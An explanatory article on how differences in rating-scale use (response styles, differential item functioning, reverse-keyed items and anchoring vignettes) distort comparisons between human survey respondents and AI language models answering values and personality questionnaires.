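# Correcting for Differences in Rating Scale Use When Comparing the Values of AI Models and Human Populations

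## Why can two respondents with the same values give different ratings?

Surveys usually measure values by asking respondents for ratings, such as a number from 1 to 10 in answer to "How important is God in your life?" Researchers then average the numbers to compare countries, age groups or, since the early 2020s, AI language models. A 7 from one respondent may not mean the same as a 7 from another, though most such comparisons assume it does. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, give the example of a happiness scale from 0 to 100 on which one person's 70 corresponds to another person's 80.

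Such differences can reverse a ranking. The Indian state of Kerala has the country's highest literacy and longevity. It also has by far the highest rate of reported illness, while Bihar, where lives are shorter and medical care is poor, has one of the lowest. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, quote this comparison from the economist Amartya Sen, who adds that Americans report even more of the same illnesses than Keralites do. Ranking the three places by self-reported illness would put Bihar first for health and the United States last. Knowledge probably explains part of the pattern, since a villager who has never seen a doctor has no diagnosis to report. But part of it plausibly comes from differences in how unwell people must feel before they call themselves ill.

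### Latent positions and thresholds

Baumgartner and Weijters, in *Methodological issues in cross-cultural research*, describe five steps in answering a survey question: understanding the question, recalling relevant information, forming a judgement, mapping that judgement onto the available options, and sometimes editing the answer to make a better impression. Scale use is the fourth step, the way a respondent turns a judgement into a point on the rating scale.

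The usual statistical model of a rating combines a latent position with a set of thresholds. The latent position is the unobserved level of the value or attitude that the rating should report, and it can lie anywhere on a continuous line. The thresholds divide this line into answer categories, so a respondent answers 5 when their position lies between their 4/5 and 5/6 thresholds.

In this model, two people can have different thresholds. For example, Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2009), in *Slipping Anchor?*, imagine two people whose memories work equally well. The one with a university degree reports no problems remembering things, while the one with only a primary education reports moderate problems.

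An invented example with numbers makes the consequences easier to see. Ana and Ben both rate fare-dodging on public transport from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Their latent position is how acceptable they find it, in arbitrary units. Each of Ben's thresholds lies 20 units below Ana's:

| Answer | Ana gives it for positions | Ben gives it for positions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 to 60 | 30 to 40 |
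| 6 | 60 to 70 | 40 to 50 |
| 7 | 70 to 80 | 50 to 60 |

If Ana and Ben both hold position 55 on fare-dodging, Ana answers 5 and Ben answers 7, so a researcher records a two-point disagreement even though they agree. If Ana is at 75 and Ben is still at 55, both answer 7, and the data don't show the 20-unit difference between them. If Ana is at 65, she finds fare-dodging more acceptable than Ben does but gives a lower rating, 6 against his 7.

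### Differential item functioning and response styles

Respondents with the same underlying position can differ systematically in how they answer the same question. Survey researchers call this differential item functioning (DIF), where an "item" is a single question or statement in a questionnaire. The term comes from educational testing, where an item has DIF if equally able people have unequal chances of answering it correctly. According to King and colleagues, testers adopted the term to replace "item bias", partly because the older phrase was politically charged.

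DIF can come from the wording of the question or from the answer categories. Baumgartner and Weijters report a case in which Danes seemed far more tolerant than other Europeans of immigrants involved in crime. The Danish translation had used a word for "crime" broad enough to include traffic violations, so Danes were answering a different question, and adjusting thresholds could not correct for that. Translation can also change the answer categories. "Strongly agree" can become *fortement d'accord* in French, which is literal but sounds odd, or *tout à fait d'accord*, which is a little stronger and sounds natural. Respondents choose unfamiliar-sounding labels less often, whatever they think of the statement. In this case, a researcher who knew the thresholds of both language groups could, in principle, convert one group's answers into the other's.

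Some habits of scale use run through a whole questionnaire. A response style is a tendency to answer in a certain way whatever the question says, and the literature concentrates on four:

- acquiescence, a preference for the agreeing or positive side;
- disacquiescence, a preference for the negative side;
- extreme responding, a preference for the end points;
- midpoint responding, a preference for the middle.

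An acquiescent respondent has low thresholds throughout the scale, and an extreme responder reaches the outermost categories sooner than others do. In the research that Baumgartner and Weijters review, people in more individualistic countries tend to choose the extremes more often and to agree or pick the midpoint less often. People who answer in their native language use the extremes more than people who answer in English as a second language. The effect reverses for questions about emotions, apparently because words like "furious" feel weaker in a foreign language, so respondents need less anger to choose them.

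Benjamin and colleagues reduce all four styles to two numbers per respondent. The shifter describes how high a respondent's ratings run, and the stretcher describes how much of the scale they cover. Let *w* be the rating that people would give on average to some state of affairs, and let *c* be a central point on the scale. Then, apart from random error,

rating − *c* = shifter + stretcher × (*w* − *c*).

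An average respondent has a shifter of 0 and a stretcher of 1. Acquiescence raises the shifter and disacquiescence lowers it, while extreme responding raises the stretcher and midpoint responding lowers it. On a 0–100 scale with *c* = 50, a respondent with a shifter of 10 and a stretcher of 1 answers 40 where an average respondent would answer 30, and 90 where an average respondent would answer 80. A respondent with a shifter of 0 and a stretcher of 0.5 answers 40 and 65 to the same questions. These two respondents give the same rating on one question and differ by 25 points on the other even though they hold the same values, so no single correction in points works for every question.

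In a sample of 3,358 online workers, Benjamin and colleagues found that a straight line translated one group's ratings into another's reasonably well. This doesn't show that equal steps on the scale stand for equal steps in the latent position, because everyone's ratings could curve in the same way. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) found experimentally that scale use departs only mildly from linearity. It then replicated more than 40,000 coefficient estimates from over 80 economics papers on wellbeing. The signs of effects were very robust to such departures, but estimates of their relative sizes were unreliable. These results give some support to conclusions about which of two populations cares more about equality, but less support to claims that the gap is twice as large as the gap on tradition.

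### The identification problem

Averaging over many respondents would remove random differences in scale use. But the characteristics researchers want to compare, such as education or nationality, may be correlated with both values and thresholds.

A little algebra shows why the ratings cannot settle the matter. Let *x* be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. Membership moves the latent position by β and moves threshold number *k* by γₖ. A respondent then answers above category *k* when

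β*x* + individual variation > baseline thresholdₖ + γₖ*x*.

Subtracting β*x* from both sides shows that the group affects the answers only through the difference γₖ − β. A group whose values lie 20 units higher (β = 20, every γ = 0) therefore produces exactly the same distribution of answers as a group with ordinary values and thresholds 20 units lower (β = 0, every γ = −20). So does a group with values 10 units higher and thresholds 10 units lower, or one with values 10 units *lower* and thresholds 30 units lower. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of γₖ − β but doesn't separate γₖ from β.

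Ratings carry some information about thresholds. If group membership moves some thresholds more than others, the distances between them change, and Bago d'Uva and colleagues point out that the model can recover those distances. But this assumes that individual variation is equally wide in both groups, because a group gives more extreme answers if its views are more varied or if its thresholds are closer together.

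Benjamin and colleagues call this the fundamental identification problem of scale use. Solving it requires outside information about either the respondent's thresholds or their latent position. Anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of hypothetical people that respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves, can provide information about the thresholds. Information about the latent position can come from a measurement that doesn't depend on the respondent's rating. Bago d'Uva and colleagues, for example, had memory test scores and walking speeds as measures of memory and mobility for people over 50 in England. No comparable measurement exists for how much someone cares about tradition, so values are a harder case than most of the health questions for which researchers developed these methods.

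### Three things called value judgements

The term "value judgement" covers at least three tasks, and the World Values Survey, a long-running programme of national surveys, includes all of them.

In one task, respondents rate how important something is to them. The survey asks this about family, work, politics and religion, on four points from "very important" to "not at all important". The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory arranges ten basic values such as benevolence and power in a circle, measures importance less directly. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) explains that his portrait questionnaires describe people who hold particular values ("It is important to her to have a good time", for hedonism) and ask how much each person is like the respondent. The researcher infers the respondent's values from the answers. Schwartz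 calls these portraits "vignettes", but they are not anchoring vignettes, because respondents rate their own resemblance to the person, which really does differ from one respondent to the next. The answer scale has more options on the "like me" side because pretests showed that respondents use that side more.

Respondents may also be asked to place themselves on an attitude scale. On one item, 1 means complete agreement that "Incomes should be made more equal" and 10 means complete agreement that there should be greater incentives for individual effort. The respondent's latent position is a point between these two policies, and a high number does not measure how much the respondent cares.

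In the survey's remaining task, respondents rate how wrong 19 acts are, including cheating on taxes, abortion, euthanasia and the death penalty, on a scale from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable". They all rate the same acts instead of themselves, but they may actually disagree about those acts, so a difference in ratings doesn't prove that they use the scale differently.

The three can differ within one person. Someone may consider honesty central to their life and still be lenient about other people cheating on their taxes. The same respondent's thresholds can also vary from question to question, a form of DIF that King and colleagues allow for. A correction that works for importance ratings therefore may not work for ratings of wrongness.

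### Language models as respondents

Researchers started giving these questionnaires to language models because human answers were already available for comparison. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, notes that the latest completed wave of the World Values Survey alone covers 153,716 people in 80 countries. Johnson adapted the survey's items for two Google models, LaMDA and PaLM, in 2022. A year later, another team collected 1,000 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and compared them with the answers of people in 65 nations. Researchers have also given models Schwartz's questionnaires, and the systematic review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) found his theory to be the most widely used framework for studying values in models. The studies have grown quickly in scale. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) put World Values Survey items to 106 models in about 31.8 million queries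 and converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values.

A single respondent is harder to define for a model than for a person. When Johnson asked LaMDA how important family was in its life, it answered "super important". When asked "How important or not important is family in your life?", it ranked friends above family. Chance may explain some of the difference between these few outputs from an old system, but they show why a model's name is not enough to define a respondent. A model respondent is one language model with a fixed prompt, language and sampling settings (which control how random its choice of words is), which the researcher treats as a single survey respondent. *Do LLMs Have Values?* similarly computes a separate score for each pairing of model and context. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia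 and Wulff (2026) presented every item in a fresh conversation, in the wording that people had received, and plotted each model as one point beside 20,993 humans.

A model that answers a questionnaire many times is still one respondent rather than a population. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) ran a 57-item portrait questionnaire 300 times on each of six models, under five prompts. The spread of answers under any one prompt measures how much a single respondent's answers vary. The spread in a national sample also reflects differences among thousands of people in their values and in their thresholds for choosing a rating.

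The same algebra describes the identification problem for models if *x* is 1 for a language model and 0 for a person. If a model rates euthanasia two points more justifiable than the average Spaniard does, its latent position may be higher, its thresholds may be lower, or both. Lower thresholds are plausible because Meyer and colleagues traced most of the variation between models on a personality inventory to a bias toward one end of the scale. Outside information about a model's latent position is also hard to find. The obvious source is its conduct in open-ended conversation, but *Large Language Model Psychometrics* reports that the values models express there frequently diverge from their questionnaire scores. Scale use could produce that divergence, but so could the lack of a stable value for either method to measure.

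## How differently do language models and people use rating scales?

Researchers can learn something about scale use from ratings alone if a questionnaire contains statements that point in opposite directions. For example, "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" both measure neuroticism, the tendency towards anxiety and distress. Psychologists call the first a forward-keyed item, because agreement indicates a high level of the trait, and the second a reverse-keyed item, because agreement indicates a low level. A respondent who agrees with both is probably inclined to agree regardless of content. This inference assumes that both items measure the same trait, and that assumption is the outside information needed to separate latent positions from thresholds.

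### Separating the trait from the bias

To compare 56 language models with 20,993 people, Meyer and colleagues wrote each rating as

rating = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + random error.

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), and *θ* is the respondent's latent position in scale points. The keying *k* is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed items, so a higher *θ* raises ratings of forward-keyed items and lowers ratings of reverse-keyed items. The bias *b* acts as the shifter and is the same for both kinds of item.

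Averaging over many items removes most of the random error and leaves

forward mean = *θ* + *b*

reverse mean = 2*m* − *θ* + *b*.

Subtracting one mean from the other eliminates *b*, and adding them eliminates *θ*. This gives two estimates for every respondent:

trait = *m* + ½(forward mean − reverse mean)

bias = ½(forward mean + reverse mean) − *m*.

Suppose that a person and a model both average 4.2 on the forward items of a neuroticism questionnaire, but differ on the reverse items:

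| Respondent | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Estimated trait | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Model | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 | +1.0 |

For the model, half the difference between the means is 0.2, which puts the trait at 3.2. Half the sum of the means is 4.0, one point above the midpoint. With forward items only, the two respondents would look equally neurotic. With reverse items only, rescored so that 5 becomes 1 and so on, the person would still score 4.2 but the model would score 2.2. Reverse keying corrects the model's score to 3.2 when a questionnaire has equal numbers of both kinds of item, because averaging the rescored answers cancels the bias.

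### What the comparison found

The main test was a 300-item inventory of five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. Of the 56 models, 46 were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and had 1 to 70 billion parameters. The other ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. Meyer and colleagues set the randomness of the output to zero and collected one set of answers from each model.

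They then correlated the forward means with the reverse means across respondents. The correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with high forward means have low reverse means, and positive if they differ mainly in bias, because both means rise and fall together. It ranged from −0.69 for agreeableness to −0.82 for neuroticism among people, and from +0.61 for agreeableness to +0.81 for extraversion among models. Models that agreed more with the statements about worrying also tended to agree more with the statements about staying calm.

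Under the equation above, the correlation *ρ* converts directly into the share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias:

bias share = variance of *b* / (variance of *b* + variance of *θ*) = (1 + *ρ*) / 2.

For neuroticism, the correlation of +0.68 among models gives a bias share of 84%, and the correlation of −0.82 among people gives 9%. Across the five traits, the bias share was 81–90% among models and 9–16% among people.

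The result holds without the five models that gave the same number to all 300 items. The correlations still lie between +0.55 and +0.74, which corresponds to shares of 78–87%. Dropping the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation hardly changed the correlations, so trouble with words like "not" doesn't explain the result. The bias ran towards high numbers in some models and low numbers in others, so a researcher can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every model's ratings.

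Bias of this kind can make a questionnaire seem more reliable than it is. Researchers often use Cronbach's alpha to check whether the items of a scale agree with one another, and it is close to 1 when they do. Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of risk-taking, some of them questionnaires and some choice tasks, for a total of 29. On measures where all or nearly all items were forward-keyed, the models' alphas ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which a psychologist would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced measures, the agreement between items fell to about zero. Across all 29, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated with the agreement between items at −0.95 in models but only −0.41 in people.

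Larger open-weight models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. Proprietary models were less biased than open-weight ones. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice the median person's on openness and extraversion. The correlation between forward and reverse means was also weaker among proprietary models, but still positive. Because there were only ten of these models, Meyer and colleagues don't generalise from that correlation.

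### How much does the bias share prove?

The bias share is a ratio, so it rises when respondents differ less in the trait, even if their biases stay the same size. A share of 81–90% therefore doesn't by itself show that models are more biased than people. Suppose people's positions have a standard deviation of 0.6 points and their biases have a standard deviation of 0.2. The variances are 0.36 and 0.04, so the bias share is 0.04 / 0.40, or 10%. If models' biases have the same standard deviation but their positions have a standard deviation of only 0.1, their bias share is 0.04 / 0.05, or 80%.

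Meyer and colleagues found that the models' estimated traits clustered near the midpoint on all five traits. A respondent who ignores the content of the items also scores there, because equal mean responses to forward and reverse items give a trait estimate of exactly 3. Models might well have similar personalities, since companies train them towards similar behaviour as helpful assistants, but their estimates should then cluster around an assistant's profile, such as high agreeableness and low neuroticism. For the small open-weight models that dominate the sample, disregard for content therefore explains the clustering better than a shared personality does.

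The absolute size of the bias matters more for comparisons between a model and a population. On an index that averages the size of the bias over several measures, proprietary models scored 0.23, open-weight models 0.48 and the average person 0.09. The human figure is a poor guide to how biased individuals are, because it comes from answers averaged over everyone, and one person's upward bias cancels another's downward bias. But it is a fair benchmark for comparing one model with a national mean, because the same cancelling happens in that mean.

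None of the 29 measures was a values questionnaire, and there is reason to doubt that the numbers would carry over to one. The models' average bias was 0.30 on the personality measures and 0.51 on the risk measures. A given model's bias was fairly stable within one questionnaire but less so between questionnaires and choice tasks. A researcher who wants to correct a model's value ratings would therefore have to estimate the bias on value items, which often isn't possible. For example, the 21 Schwartz portraits in the European Social Survey, which covers about 30 countries, contain no reverse-keyed items from which to calculate a bias.

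Reversed items take work to write and seem to make human answers slightly less valid. As an easier alternative, Meyer and colleagues suggest keeping the wording and reversing the answer scale for half of the items, but nobody has tested this. Reversing the scale for all items did not remove the pattern.

### Distortions that reverse keying misses

The response equation allows for only one kind of difference in scale use, a constant shift. Its estimates can go wrong without warning if respondents differ in other ways. In this invented example, four respondents all have a true position of 4.2:

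| Scale use | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Estimated trait | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 4.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0 |
| All ratings half a point higher | 4.7 | 2.3 | 4.2 | +0.5 |
| Ratings half as far from the midpoint | 3.6 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Scale read backwards | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 0 |

Reverse keying recovers the right position for the respondent whose ratings are all too high. It places the respondent with compressed ratings (a stretcher of 0.5) too close to the middle and the one who reads the scale backwards on the wrong side of it. It estimates zero bias for both of these respondents, so their ratings look undistorted.

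Models give compressed ratings when researchers use them to simulate survey respondents. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees, with details such as age, education and position, and had the models answer 68 questions about work as each employee. A real employee's answers had a standard deviation of 1.19 points across the questions, compared with 0.79 for a simulated employee's. The models chose the ends of the scale 22 percentage points less often than the real employees and the midpoint 17 percentage points more often, although the prompt included an instruction to use the full range.

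In the same audit, the constant shift was much smaller than the work of Meyer and colleagues might suggest. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured agreement with a balanced set of forward and reverse items, so that the content cancelled out. On average, the models agreed more than people did, by 0.24 human standard deviations. The shifts of the 37 models had a standard deviation of about 0.4 in the same units, so the models differed less from one another than people do. Part of that gap is an artefact, because each model's figure is an average over 100 simulated employees and contains less random error than one person's answers. Some models still differed widely, with GPT-5.4 at 0.89 above the human average and Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.54 below it. All six Claude models were below the human average. On a questionnaire without reverse-keyed items, GPT-5.4 would appear to hold almost any attitude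 more strongly than Claude Sonnet 5.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also found a negative correlation between forward and reverse items in all 31 models on which they ran this check, whereas Meyer and colleagues had found positive correlations. The two results are compatible because Meyer and colleagues compared models with one another, and each model had its own bias. Within one model, the simulated employees have different profiles but share the model's bias, and a bias that is the same for everyone cannot produce a positive correlation. The negative correlations show that these models' answers depended on which way a statement pointed, although the answers resembled human ones slightly less on reversed statements than on forward ones.

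Compression can be explained without thresholds. A model that knows only a few facts about an employee has to guess how that person would answer, and the safest guess is close to the average. A follow-up audit, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), supports this explanation. It tested 14 "decision models", a type of language model introduced in autumn 2026 that returns a probability for every point on the scale instead of writing an answer. When the researchers used the rounded expected value of each set of probabilities as the answer, the answers were concentrated on too few points. When they drew an answer at random according to the probabilities, the distribution was much closer to the human one. Whether the same model output looked compressed therefore depended on how the researchers turned it into a rating. This explanation fits simulated respondents better than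 models that answer for themselves, because those models aren't guessing someone else's answer.

The shift can also depend on how a researcher obtains the answers. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Luna both as an ordinary text model and as a decision model. In the follow-up audit, it agreed more than people by 0.53 human standard deviations when it wrote its answers and by 1.48 when it returned probabilities. The prompts also differed, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė could not confirm that both services run the same underlying model. Even so, a correction worked out for one version would fail for the other.

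### Yes/no questions

Yes/no questions invite acquiescence in people, and Braun (2025) tested five models for it in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*. He asked questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish, wording each in several ways. A neutral version asked whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void". Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether the model disagreed.

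In English, all five models rejected the statement more often in the plain yes/no version than in the neutral one, with the number of rejections rising by between 31% and 203%. Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no", even where "no" signals agreement, as in answers to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" His counts fit better with a tendency to reject the statement, whether that takes a "yes" or a "no". Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option, such as "valid", 2,915 times out of 3,394 in the neutral version, so a consistent respondent would answer "no" to the "disagree" version 2,915 times. The model did so only 1,390 times, and the other four models also said "no" to this version less often than consistency requires. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

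*Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (Lu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) reports a similar pattern for statements about values rather than contract clauses. Several models asked to simulate human answers judged the statements more negatively with two options than with a continuous scale. By contrast, most of the 37 models in the Lithuanian audit leaned slightly towards agreement on rating scales. A model may therefore lean in opposite directions on rating scales and yes/no questions, in which case no single shifter describes it.

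### Reading the scale backwards

Many surveys number their answers so that 1 means "agree strongly" and 5 means "disagree strongly". Human respondents see or hear these labels. A model that receives only "Scale: 1-5" has to infer the direction. If it takes 5 to mean strong agreement, its answers will be reversed.

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, found strong signs of this error in two small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models simulated 685 respondents in each of 30 countries on 42 questions from the European Social Survey. For each question, Wang correlated the simulated country averages with the real ones. Qwen's median correlation was 0.44, but on 11 questions the correlation was negative, meaning the model tended to rank the countries in reverse. Ten of these were among the 13 questions where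 a higher number means less of what the question asks about. The lowest correlation, −0.82, was on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. A model with no information about attitudes in these countries would produce a correlation near zero, so −0.82 suggests that Qwen had the right associations but reversed the scale.

An experiment on 22 of the questions confirmed this. Wang varied whether the prompt named the respondent's country and whether it explained the end points in words. When the prompt gave only numbers, adding the country improved the ranking on questions numbered in the expected direction and worsened it on those numbered backwards. When the prompt explained the end points, adding the country improved the ranking on both kinds of question, including eight of the ten backwards-numbered questions in the main analysis, and the gap between the two kinds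 disappeared. Llama showed the same interaction between country and labels.

Larger models may infer the direction of a scale more reliably, but Wang did not test this. Naming the end points takes only a few words and prevents reversed answers, which no threshold correction applied afterwards would fix.

### A respondent that always picks the midpoint

Scale use can also distort a comparison when the model's answers are all the same. Many studies measure how closely a model's values match a group's by the distance between their ratings. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, did this for ten proprietary and open-weight models and 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. Their prompts named the end points in words, so the models had the information that was missing from Wang's number-only prompts. For each question, the alignment between a person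 and a model was

1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options,

and they averaged this over the questions that all ten models had answered. The models were better aligned with richer, more educated and less religious Europeans. Among countries, Sweden came first and Bulgaria last.

To see how much of this could come from scale use, Wightman and colleagues added an artificial respondent that always picks the exact middle of the scale. It has no values, yet it was closer to some groups than to others, because alignment falls as the distance between answers grows. For example, two groups might both be evenly split on a five-point question. In one, half the people answer 2 and half answer 4, so everyone is one point from the middle and the alignment is 0.8. In the other, half answer 1 and half answer 5, so everyone is two points away and the alignment is 0.6. The artificial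 respondent seems to share the first group's values more, although neither group leans either way.

Wightman and colleagues treat such differences as response style. But the comparison can't show whether the people who give ratings near the middle hold moderate views or are just cautious.

The pattern across groups differed between the artificial respondent and the real models, and Wightman and colleagues conclude that a preference for moderate answers doesn't explain their main findings. But they think it may contribute for some groups, especially with models that often choose the midpoint, including Mistral Large and a version of Claude Opus (4.7 according to the main text, 4.6 according to the appendix). All three had higher overall alignment than the remaining seven models. Part of that advantage may come from answering near the middle, where no respondent is more than half the scale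 away.

The gaps between groups are also small. Alignment differed by 0.0385 between the people most and least comfortable with their household income, and by 0.0896 between Sweden and Bulgaria. On a five-point question, these gaps are about 0.2 and 0.45 points. Modest differences in how readily people choose the end points could produce them.

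## How do anchoring vignettes correct a rating?

Reverse-keyed items reveal a constant shift in a respondent's ratings, but they don't detect compressed ratings or a scale read backwards. Anchoring vignettes can in principle correct all three. Everyone rates the same hypothetical people, so differences between respondents' ratings of the same person should come only from scale use and random error. A researcher can then use those differences to correct the self-ratings.

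### What respondents rate

The main example of King and colleagues, who introduced the technique, concerns political efficacy, the influence people have over their government. Respondents rated how much say they had in getting the government to deal with issues that interest them, from 1 ("no say at all") to 5 ("unlimited say"). They then answered the same question about five people who all lack clean drinking water:

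- Alison and her neighbours back an opposition candidate who has promised to solve the problem and seems likely to win.
- Imelda and her neighbours are collecting signatures for a petition to the political parties.
- Jane could vote for an opposition party that promises to help, but she expects the government to win whatever she does.
- Toshiro's local leaders could solve the problem but have put industrial development first.
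- Moses can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and keeps quiet.

King and colleagues intended this order to run from the most political say to the least. They recommend showing respondents the vignettes in random order and, where possible, giving the characters names that fit the respondent's culture and sex. The descriptions leave out age, occupation and other details unrelated to political say, so that respondents imagine someone otherwise like themselves.

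*Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide on King's website, advises against asking respondents to imagine themselves in each situation, because people gave more extreme and less stable answers when they had to picture misfortunes happening to them. The guide also recommends asking for the self-rating first, since the vignettes could influence it. In *Improving Anchoring Vignettes*, Hopkins and King later treated that influence instead as a way to show respondents what the question means.

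### The two assumptions

Response consistency is the assumption that a respondent uses the same thresholds to rate the vignettes and themselves. If τᵢₖ is the latent position at which respondent *i* moves from answer *k* to answer *k* + 1 in the self-rating, the same τᵢₖ must apply to every vignette. The thresholds may still differ between respondents and between survey questions. King and colleagues give the example of people who feel inferior to the characters and set a higher threshold for saying that they themselves have "a lot of say" than for saying it of the characters, so their vignette ratings would give the wrong thresholds for their self-ratings.

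Vignette equivalence is the assumption that all respondents perceive the same level in a vignette, apart from random error. Respondent *i* perceives the level in vignette *j* as

θⱼ + random error,

where θⱼ has no subscript *i* because it is the same for everyone. The assumption fails if some respondents take a vignette to be about influence through elections and others take it to be about personal connections. King and colleagues came across a failure of this kind when they considered describing a very healthy person as someone who can run 20 kilometres. Some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would even consider running so far must be peculiar or mentally ill, and so less healthy than someone who could run only five.

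The correction can help even if response consistency holds only roughly. *Anchoring Vignettes* explains this with simple arithmetic. Let *A* be the respondent's actual level, *D*ₛ the effect of scale use on the self-rating and *D*ᵥ its effect on the vignette ratings. Subtracting the second effect from the self-rating leaves

(*A* + *D*ₛ) − *D*ᵥ = *A* + (*D*ₛ − *D*ᵥ).

If scale use raises the self-rating by 2 points and the vignette ratings by 1.5, the correction reduces the error from 2 points to 0.5. According to the guide, the correction should reduce the error in most cases because the same person, with the same habits, gives both ratings. But if scale use raises the self-rating by 0.5 and lowers the vignette ratings by 1, the correction increases the error from 0.5 to 1.5.

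### Ranking the respondent among the vignettes

The simplest correction replaces the self-rating with the respondent's place among the vignettes. Let *y* be the self-rating and *z*₁ to *z*ⱼ the respondent's ratings of *J* vignettes, from the lowest intended level to the highest. The corrected rank *C* is

- 1 if *y* < *z*₁
- 2 if *y* = *z*₁
- 3 if *z*₁ < *y* < *z*₂
- and so on, up to 2*J* if *y* equals the rating of the highest vignette and 2*J* + 1 if *y* exceeds it.

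There are 2*J* + 1 ranks because a respondent's self-rating can equal their rating of any of the *J* vignettes or fall into one of the *J* + 1 spaces below, between and above those ratings.

Suppose that A and B rate themselves and two vignettes on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Respondent | Self-rating | Lower vignette | Higher vignette | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

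A has the higher self-rating, but A's level only matches the higher vignette, while B's exceeds it, so the correction reverses their order. It requires only the two assumptions and a fixed order of vignettes, without a statistical model or information about age or education.

The ranks are less precise than they appear because two different positions can fall into the same answer category. The number of categories also limits how many ranks are available. A respondent who places five vignettes in strict order on a five-point scale has used every category, so their self-rating must equal one of the vignette ratings. They can therefore reach only the five even-numbered ranks out of eleven.

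Many respondents give two vignettes the same rating or put them in the wrong order. More than one of the conditions above can then be true at once, and *C* becomes a range from the lowest matching rank to the highest. Wand, King and Lau, in *anchors*, the manual for a software package that applies the method, list all 13 ways to order a self-rating and two vignettes. Only four of them produce a range. These examples include all four:

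| Vignette ratings | Self-rating | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|
| Tied (5 and 5) | 3 | 1 |
| Tied (5 and 5) | 5 | 2 to 4 |
| Reversed (6 and 4) | 4 | 1 to 4 |
| Reversed (6 and 4) | 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Reversed (6 and 4) | 6 | 2 to 5 |
| Reversed (6 and 4) | 7 | 5 |

A range of 1 to 5 contains no information. But ties and reversals do no harm if the self-rating lies clearly above or below the vignettes involved. King and Wand, quoted in *An extended hierarchical ordered probit model robust to heteroskedastic vignette perceptions* (Huang, Wang and Zheng, 2021), compare this to judging height. Someone might not know which of two trees, 200 and 206 feet tall, is taller, but would still know that both are taller than themselves.

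To plot a distribution, a researcher has to decide how to treat respondents who have a range of ranks. Dropping them is safe only if they resemble everyone else. King and colleagues originally divided each of these respondents equally among the ranks in their range, which King (2007), in *Anchoring Vignettes for Interpersonally Incomparable Survey Responses*, called "wrong, but simple". This can make the distribution look flatter than it is. Wand and colleagues describe a regression that uses characteristics such as age and education to estimate how likely each rank in the range is. They also describe a worst case, which places respondents within their ranges so that they bunch together in as few ranks as possible.

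The choice of method matters when there are many ranges. In a survey of political freedom, Wand and colleagues compared East Asia with Oceania using six vignettes, and the four methods produced quite different distributions. With only three of the vignettes, there were fewer ranges, and the distributions looked almost the same except in the worst case.

### Measuring distances as well as order

Ranks don't show how far a respondent is from a vignette. King and colleagues also give a linear version, which they use mainly to explain the logic. Suppose that there is no random error and that each respondent turns a latent position μ into a rating along a straight line:

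*y* = *a* + *b*μ

*z*₁ = *a* + *b*θ₁

*z*₂ = *a* + *b*θ₂.

The numbers *a* and *b* belong to the respondent and do the work of the shifter and the stretcher. Response consistency allows the same *a* and *b* in all three equations, and vignette equivalence makes θ₁ and θ₂ the same for everyone. The latent scale has no natural zero or unit, so a researcher can set the lower vignette to 0 and the higher one to 1. Then *a* = *z*₁ and *b* = *z*₂ − *z*₁, which gives

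μ = (*y* − *z*₁) / (*z*₂ − *z*₁).

For A this is (6 − 4) / (6 − 4) = 1, the level of the higher vignette. For B it is (5 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 1.5, so B is above the higher vignette by half the distance between the two.

The formula also handles the distortions that reverse keying misses. Suppose that the four respondents from the reverse-keying example, whose true position is 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, also rate two vignettes with true levels of 2 and 4:

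| Scale use | Self-rating | Vignette ratings | Linear correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 4.2 | 2 and 4 | 1.1 |
| All ratings half a point higher | 4.7 | 2.5 and 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Ratings half as far from the midpoint | 3.6 | 2.5 and 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Scale read backwards | 1.8 | 4 and 2 | 1.1 |

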